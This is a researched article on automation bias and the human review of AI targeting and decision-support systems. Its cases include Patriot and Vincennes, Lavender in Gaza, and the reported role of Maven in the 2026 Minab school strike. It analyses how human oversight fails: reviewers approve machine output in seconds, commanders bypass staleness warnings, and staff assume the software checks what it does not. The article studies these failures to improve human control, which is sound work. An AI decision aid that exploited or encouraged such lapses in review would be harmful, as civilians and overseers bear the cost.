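Military Strategy Magazine reports more basic weaknesses in experiments that the US Army War College ran with staff officers from Army Northern Command. The language models could not calculate reliably or really reason about geography, and they lacked dependable long-term memory. Models have improved quickly, so these faults may already have shrunk. Staff who learned to double-check distances might be spending effort on a weakness the current model no longer has.

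The most striking figures in favour of machine advice come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments. In the third, in September 2025, the software drafted courses of action in under a minute. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because Air Force training doesn't typically cover a scenario like the one in the test, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

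If the figures held in a real operation, algorithm aversion could do far more damage than automation bias. A commander who always chose her staff's plan would pick an invalid plan about half the time, compared with 3 percent of the time if she always chose the software's. But the experiment measured the quality of plans, and the published results don't show whether officers could identify the software's invalid plans.

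The quantity of advice can also make checking impossible. In the previous DASH experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is around 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, one program's rate before a possible adjustment, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Officers who can't read 300 options have to rely on the software again to rank them.

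### What training has been shown to change

Defense One (2026) credited West Point's AI education for the cadets' results and wrote that the efforts "seemed to work". The academy had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–2025 year, and all its cadets learn to work with AI tools. But Kahn and colleagues accept that their study can't prove that training made the difference, because they had no scores from before the training and no group of cadets who had missed it.

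Evidence on whether professional experience protects against automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found that the bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it had used paid online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. This is encouraging for armies, but the radiologists who followed false suggestions on mammograms were also experts at a familiar task, and their experience only reduced the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more senior residents were also much less prone to automation bias, though the sample was small.

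Experience may even increase errors of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more susceptible to them than inexperienced ones. A pilot who has seen the warning system work on many flights has more reason to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. If the same applies to targeting, experienced users of a DSS could be better than newcomers at spotting an object it has wrongly labeled a launcher, but worse at noticing a clinic it has failed to flag.

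Practice with the system might help, depending on what officers see during it. If the software works perfectly in every exercise, they may learn to stop checking its output. The review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people stay more alert when accuracy varies, so instructors could plant errors in exercises. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people came to distrust a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. Instructors would have to show officers both where the system fails and how rarely it fails elsewhere, or they might replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

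None of these studies randomly assigned serving officers to training and then counted their mistakes with a real DSS. An army could run such a trial fairly cheaply. It would train half the officers, give all of them the same exercise with some wrong recommendations and some missing alerts, and record how often each half accepted bad advice, rejected good advice and missed what the software had left out. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether the effects of the training had lasted.

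## Why is it hard to overrule a system that is wrong?

To override a recommendation, an officer has to notice that something is wrong, be sure enough to act on her doubt, and act before the strike. The experiments on accepting advice showed people a picture and a suggestion and gave them a few seconds to decide. But a targeting officer may review sound recommendations for hours before a bad one arrives, and by then she may struggle to catch it. Engineers encountered this problem in factories and cockpits decades before armies had AI.

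### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case it failed. Designers automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but they left people the tasks they did not know how to automate. These included the hardest one, taking over when something unusual happened.

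The rest of the time, the person had to keep watch, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can be used to detect the event, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

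Operators also had to judge a machine that their employer had installed because it did the job better than they could, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer used more factors and worked faster than a person, so nobody could check in real time whether it was following its rules. Operators could only judge whether a decision looked acceptable, and they had little reason to prefer their own judgement if management had already concluded that human judgement wasn't good enough for such decisions.

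Military staff can check some of the advice a system gives them. An analyst can look at the image behind a detection, and a commander may have information from a phone call that the software lacks. But when a program ranks 200 targets by combining radar tracks, intercepted calls and old database entries, no officer can redo the ranking by hand to see whether number 14 belongs above number 15.

### Losing the picture, then the skill

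Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer without warning has no time to do this. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop".

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task that was partly automated by an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out and were only receiving information. An officer using a DSS may be worse off, because a DSS that gives bad advice usually keeps running, so she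 has to discover the failure before she can start recovering from it.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task and divided the work between person and computer in different ways. People recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. They also did worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This was one laboratory task with 1990s software, but it is some evidence against assuming that a commander and a program will plan better together than apart.

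Skills fade more slowly than awareness, and they take longer to rebuild. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may have become a beginner again, yet will have to take over just when the process needs unusual handling. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand. An analyst who spent years searching raw drone video may see at once that the software has put its yellow box around a fuel tanker, but a successor who has only ever reviewed boxes may not.

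The US Army found this kind of skill loss among officers who controlled Patriot air-defence missiles. Their training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The choice of what to practise contributed at least as much to this loss as the automation did.

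### Patriot in 2003: trusting a wrong classification

US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of how the Army had reached the point where such accidents could happen.

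On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. One was that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those Iraq might fire, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them.

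The crew did check the classification by sending an electronic query to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have replied automatically, but they got no reply. The inquiry thought that a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's equipment without any warning in the cockpit. But the software also used a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the crew's check seemed to provide new support for the classification when it partly repeated the same evidence.

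A wider picture of the airspace would have given the crew new information, but the battery didn't have one because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, either.

The crew had about one minute according to the British summary, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley, and neither source specifies when the count begins. Waiting would probably have helped, since the British inquiry found that the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

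Hawley traces this habit to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army believed that Patriot had performed very well. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this warning was never included in training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The crews were good at the drills and took this to mean they were ready for combat.

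The rules also favoured firing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A crew that wrongly held its fire might have been killed, and any survivors would have had much more to explain.

Patriot crews had good reason to act quickly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. A crew that stopped to question every track might have let one through. But the Board also counted some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones,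 and a crew seeing a warning would have had roughly even odds of aiming at a friendly aircraft. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the Board wanted operators to have more control in skies full of friendly aircraft.

### The second look that failed

After losing the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the software could keep tracking targets but nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

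The director had the power to stop the attack, but he either had never known which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten under pressure. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging him in hindsight.

Accounts differ on what the people involved were looking at. According to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the aircraft. In his 2017 account, radar interference had created a track with no object behind it, and the Patriot missile found the F/A-18 when it searched for a target. In either version, adding people didn't help because they were all relying on the same false track.

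These accidents still happen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a Navy investigation into a cruiser that fired on an American jet in December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthis. The ship had mistaken the jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

### USS Vincennes in 1988: misreading correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results. In an endorsement included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, a decision that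 remained "a matter for human judgment". The official record therefore doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' description of the crew as rejecting the system's correct identification of an airliner, because the system had given them no such identification.

Aegis had the correct altitude for the airliner, which was climbing, and the captain received accurate figures until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a member of the crew began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The order to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after his first such report, with the airliner above 13,000 feet. Three colleagues shared his belief, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached it independently, and never found a satisfactory explanation for the mistake.

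Accounts also differ on what the ship's consoles showed. According to Snopes, none showed a Mode II signal, an IFF code associated with military aircraft. According to Crowe's endorsement, one console showed the signal once, or possibly twice, and this probably led the crew to label the contact an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner wasn't sending that signal. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield the airliner had just left, which served both civilian and military aircraft, and hadn't moved the setting as the airliner flew on. He may have picked up another aircraft's signal, in which case the crew attributed a real signal to the wrong plane, an easier mistake to make than imagining one.

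Crowe thought that neither error decided the outcome. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats, the aircraft was flying towards him and ignoring his warnings, and he had less than five minutes to decide. His rules of engagement, which the Navy had revised after an attack on the USS Stark, made clear that he did not have to wait to be shot at. Crowe is not an entirely detached judge, since the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that his own first public account had the airliner diving. He is right that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, but the climb was one of the few signs that the airliner was harmless, and the captain was told that it was descending.

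The Patriot crew should have doubted their system, and the Vincennes crew should have looked at theirs again. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have prevented one accident and encouraged the other. Distinguishing measurements from interpretations would have been more useful to both crews. The airliner's altitude was a radar measurement, whereas "anti-radiation missile" was a conclusion that Patriot's software drew from several measurements and some badly chosen criteria. Measurements can be wrong too, as may have happened with the F/A-18, but an officer who knows which of the two she is looking at has a better idea of how to check it.

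### What is different about advice

Patriot and Aegis crews were tracking objects that would arrive within minutes. Officers who review target lists often have more time, but they face difficulties that missile crews don't.

One reason is that people have fewer chances to catch errors as software moves from describing to recommending. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point in a panel discussion reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). If a program wrongly detects a vehicle in a satellite image, the detection passes through several people who might notice the mistake, but if a program selects an action, people have much less opportunity to catch an error before it takes effect.

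The reviewer may also have no independent information to check the advice against. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army that used it left years ago and a clinic has moved in. The software recommends a strike on that basis. The officer conscientiously looks up the building in the same database, sees it listed as a barracks, and approves the strike, so her review adds nothing. Missile crews can face this problem too, as the Tornado's missing IFF reply showed, but target reviewers are especially exposed to it because one platform supplies both the recommendation and the means of checking it.

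An officer also cannot reject an option or a warning that the system never showed her. A program might offer three ways to hit a launcher but leave out waiting until the street is empty. The officer can reject all three, but she then has to think of waiting herself and find the staff and time to plan it.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person who joins at the end of such a process may be "ornamental". She argues that focusing on the last decision distracts from earlier work such as preparing the data. In the barracks example, the person best placed to prevent the strike was whoever should have updated the database.

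### A thousand recommendations a day

Some invented numbers illustrate how these problems combine. Suppose a DSS makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong. Ten teams are always on duty, which gives 14,400 team-minutes a day, or 14.4 for each recommendation. The teams catch half of the errors and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the sound recommendations.

The teams therefore catch ten of the 20 errors, but they also reject 49 of the 980 sound recommendations. Only ten of their 59 overrides, or 17 percent, are right. Most of the overrides are mistakes because there are so few errors to find, even though the teams are ten times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a sound one.

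Staff could easily learn from this to stop overriding. A team that is told how its overrides turned out will learn that five in six were mistaken. Its commander may see the missed opportunities and delays, but not the harm avoided by catching ten errors, because those strikes never happened. If headquarters scores teams on the share of correct decisions, reviewing looks even worse. The teams get 941 of 1,000 right (931 sound recommendations accepted and ten wrong ones rejected), but they would get 980 right by approving everything without reading it.

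That score treats every mistake as equally bad. The review prevents ten wrong strikes but also stops 49 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 4.9 times as much harm as forgoing a sound one. Few commanders would hesitate to accept that trade if the wrong strike would hit a clinic. Accepting every recommendation might be the better policy when the system is only choosing which truck to repair first.

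The catch rate of one half also depends on reviewers having some way to find each error. If an error is in data they share with the software, they have almost no chance of finding it, however careful they are. In the table, reviewers still catch half of the other errors but none of those in shared data.

| Situation | Errors caught | Errors let through | Sound recommendations rejected | Share of overrides that are right |
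|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accept everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | – |
| No errors in shared data | 10 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 16 of the 20 errors in shared data | 2 | 18 | 49 | 4% |
| All 20 errors in shared data | 0 | 20 | 49 | 0% |

In the last case, the review only does harm. Doubling the number of teams would give reviewers 28.8 minutes for each recommendation, but they would spend the extra time rereading the same wrong entry.

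The 14.4 minutes are also an average. If half of the day's recommendations arrive during a four-hour battle, the teams have 4.8 minutes for each.

### Countermeasures

A common suggestion is for reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. This keeps them working on the problem, which seems to preserve awareness, judging by Endsley and Kiris's results. It also leaves a record of what they thought before the software could influence them. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all judged first, so their experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

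Making a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. An army could limit the extra work by asking for a prior judgement only on the most serious recommendations and a random sample of the rest.

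Independent data would help more with shared errors. The British inquiry thought that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had understood the wider air picture. In a targeting cell, independent data might mean a new photograph or a call to someone who knows the district. Checking against such data can take little effort if staff do it selectively. If the teams in the example checked only their 59 proposed overrides against a separate source that is right nine times in ten, they would keep nine of the ten good overrides and about five of the 49 bad ones. Nearly two thirds of the remaining overrides would then be right. To find any of the ten errors they had already let through, they would also have to check some of the recommendations they were happy with.

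The Army tried a version of this idea after 2003, when it gave Patriot battalions a new coordination centre meant to improve situation awareness and take firing decisions away from two people in a van. Hawley's team took part in a 2006 test of the centre and new software. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that produce them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still far too common. The test unit's training had gone badly, so the result may not be good evidence about the centre itself. It does show that more information is of limited use to a crew that hasn't learned to work with it.

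Better displays have some experimental support. Information about uncertainty helped participants in Mercado and colleagues' study reject bad advice, and arguments on both sides seem to have helped participants in Palod and colleagues' study a little. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on the panel that Woodcock reports, similarly proposed that a DSS show the pros and cons of several courses of action instead of a single best one.

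Crowe's advice after the Vincennes was simpler. He wanted the ship's large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted vital data placed so the captain didn't have to look back and forth between displays. A DSS should show the age of its data just as prominently, and neither change is likely to need elaborate AI. If the entry "barracks" were marked "last confirmed nine years ago," an officer would have a reason to ask whether it was still correct, even though the date wouldn't prove it wrong.

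Practice with planted errors has a more mixed record. The teams in the example would each meet an error only about once every 12 hours and miss half of them, so they would learn little from ordinary work about what errors look like. Bainbridge also warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust a computer. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and now shows crews how to question a classification. Yet Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews may have learned to recognise little beyond the planted errors. Bainbridge had pointed out that instructors cannot simulate a fault nobody knows about, so she recommended teaching general strategies for working out what has gone wrong.

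Another approach is to leave people some of the work. Engineers have proposed adaptive automation, which does more or less of a task depending on how busy the operator is and how well she is doing. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes that researchers regard it as a promising remedy for complacency and fading skills. Bainbridge's cruder idea was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Analysts could similarly search a few randomly chosen areas of raw imagery without the software's marks. This would keep them in practice and, unlike reviewing recommendations, could help them find a clinic the software had missed.

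## What has happened when armed forces used these systems in war?

The best evidence would be records of what a system recommended, what people rejected, and who turned out to be right. No army has published such records from a current war. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists citing anonymous sources and from monitoring groups that count the dead.

### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

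Israel's armed forces have used at least two AI-assisted targeting systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender processes information about people. Israel acknowledges that both exist but disputes accounts of what Lavender does.

The main account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. Commanders then let units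 act on its output without examining the intelligence behind it.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Hamas has no women in its armed wing, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But the check couldn't show whether Lavender had marked the wrong man. According to the officers, it sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

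By this account the officers understood the system fairly well. They knew roughly how often it was wrong, and one of them knew that its developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as examples of Hamas operatives. That was a good reason to ask for more evidence before approving a strike on someone whose phone records looked suspicious. The procedure didn't require more evidence, and although officers could refuse a target, 20 seconds didn't give them time to find grounds for doing so.

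The officers also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

Israel's military told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions set by law and military directives. Some of its disagreement with the officers may be about terminology, since a database can contain scores. But the military also denied that it tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, which contradicts the officers' account. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or the approval records.

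A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported part of the officers' account. It reported that on 7 October 2023, the first day of the war, commanders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods were lawful. If the dates are right, commanders loosened the rule about two weeks before they reportedly approved Lavender's lists, and the looser rule applied however a unit had found its target. Much of the harm that readers attributed to Lavender could therefore have happened even if its list had been accurate, because a correctly identified militant at home with his family was still a permitted target.

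The Gospel is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. Israel's military says that an analyst examines each recommendation. There are no public figures for how long this review takes or how often the analyst disagrees.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

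The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Klare reports senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The two numbers are similar, but the targets Maven suggested may not be the ones the military struck.

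Staff had prepared many of the targets long before the strikes, so the rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long an officer had to consider each target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how fixed sites are reviewed, based on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, keeps a list of these sites that has grown over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

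The best-documented failure of the campaign concerned one of these fixed sites.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had just learned that the war had begun and were sending the children home. Parents said the strike came 30 minutes or less after the first notice that the school was closing. One teacher recalled that the second missile came less than a minute after the first, so nobody could have noticed the mistake in time to stop the second one.

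Counts of the dead differ, partly because many bodies were hard to identify. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, matched names from dozens of sources.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157, all named | 123, none older than 13 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, revised down from 168 | 120 students |
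| UN and Iranian officials, in March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported them | 182 | 168 |

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the March figure, and *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives the CNN figure. The last row may be the result of a mix-up, since other outlets gave 168 as the Iranian count of everyone killed. The prosecutor's figure also includes a six-month-old fetus. A total close to 157 seems the most reliable, because Airwars and the prosecutor used different methods and reached totals within one death of each other.

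#### How the school stayed on the list

The school building was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which The New York Times (2026) described as a top target of the American strikes. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. Within a few years, a wall separated them and the school had its own entrance. TribLive adds that a watchtower disappeared around the same time and that murals went up in pink and blue "so bright they're visible from space". An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.

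An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the correction never reached the commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody changed the entry.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. In 2020, Congress's audit office had warned about long-standing deficiencies.

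Old photographs may not have been the main problem. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should have shown a wall, a separate entrance and a playground. Reviewers who were only checking that the building was still standing could have looked at these pictures without asking what the building was for.

They had other ways to find out. The school appeared on online maps and in Iranian business listings, and it had a website about its pupils and teachers.

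#### The warnings and the missing reviewers

Three sources told CNN that some American databases had shown users warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said that the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts could not update all the entries in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which also relays CNN's reporting.

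If these sources are right, a clearly displayed date would not have been enough to save the school. An officer can investigate a warning that applies to one target in a hundred, but if it applies to a large share of the list, she must either delay the campaign or ignore the warning. The commanders reportedly chose to ignore it.

The Pentagon had also lost most of the staff who helped commanders avoid harming civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025. The programme's teams worked with commanders to confirm that targets were military, helped compile no-strike lists, and suggested smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the teams by 90 percent. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, CENTCOM's own team shrank from ten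 people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

If checking each of the 1,000 targets against a recent image and an online map took 15 minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours. Ten people could do it in 25 hours each, which is just about possible in the two days before a campaign. One person working without sleep would need more than ten days. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the real team was never assigned to check every target, but the school was easy enough to find that even a quick check might have caught it.

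The full team might still have missed the error, because nobody corrected the entry during the about three years the programme existed. However, its staff would have had more reason to look at Minab once a strike was likely.

American doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which analysts test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it requested vetting. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that no one checked whether the site was still military or whether civilians were inside, but he had left the Pentagon and was judging from the outcome.

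#### What the United States has admitted

By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM kept it. A US official told CNN that the need to examine failures going back years had caused the delay. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

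The administration has not formally accepted responsibility either. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But an unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, and other unnamed officials told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault.

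The physical facts of the site are well established because anyone can examine the satellite images, but the accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the internal findings depend on anonymous sources. Several of these sources worked in organisations that might share the blame, so they had reasons to direct attention elsewhere.

### Did people fail, or did they rely too much on AI?

In March, Albergotti reported that his sources blamed the human analysts who compile target lists, who had missed the changes at the school. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that people had put on the list years earlier. He added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a program could have compared old images with new ones or simply searched the internet.

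In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's inquiry, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a cascade of preventable failures, including over-reliance on the Maven software. The pace of the campaign left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff also reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't.

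Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain why the database was wrong, and the investigators explain why nobody noticed the error. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates the findings, because the investigators also listed bad intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Palantir's defence is correct in that a program that accurately displays a false entry has not malfunctioned. But the company also said in its statement that Maven did not check whether the intelligence was sound, and some users had apparently not grasped this.

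The staff lacked an accurate mental model of the software. One sentence in a briefing could have supplied it: "Maven does not look for outdated entries." Avoiding this mistake did not require any knowledge of neural networks. Maven's error rate at recognising vehicles was irrelevant because people had added the building to the system by hand, and a heat map would not have helped either. An officer who knew about the limitation would still have needed time to check the entries herself, and a commander willing to wait.

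It's harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The false entry would have been the same, and the naval base was important enough to appear on almost any list of first-day targets. But CENTCOM probably couldn't have prepared so many targets so quickly without the software. It would have had to strike fewer targets or begin with more staff, and either might have given someone more time to examine the school.

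Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the officers reviewing Maven's lists may have lacked experience as well as time.

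### What the US military changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process, such as signs of civilian activity near a target, and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

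These changes respond to what reportedly went wrong. The public information would probably have revealed the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so a false entry can return the next time somebody draws up a list. Pentagon officials stress that the software doesn't select or remove targets and that commanders still decide on strikes.

The new flags may also encourage staff to rely on Maven to catch bad intelligence, a habit that contributed to the strike. Some staff had assumed that Maven would warn them, although it had no such function then. Now that it does, a target without a flag will look safer than before. Suppose that ten entries in a list of 1,000 are false and that staff working without flags would find five of them, leaving five. If the software flags eight and staff stop looking for the others, two remain. If it flags four and staff again stop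 looking, six remain. The Pentagon has not published how many false entries the new function finds, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Somalia, and Maven's early years

The Pentagon first used Maven in war in December 2017, when it was still mainly a tool for sifting drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the first-generation models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

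Later versions of Maven were more accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60 percent accurate overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but its accuracy still fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. An officer in 2018 who had these numbers would have had good reason to treat each detection as a hint, but it isn't known how many officers had them.

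Somalia was one of the first places where US forces used Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened to civilians there. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm.

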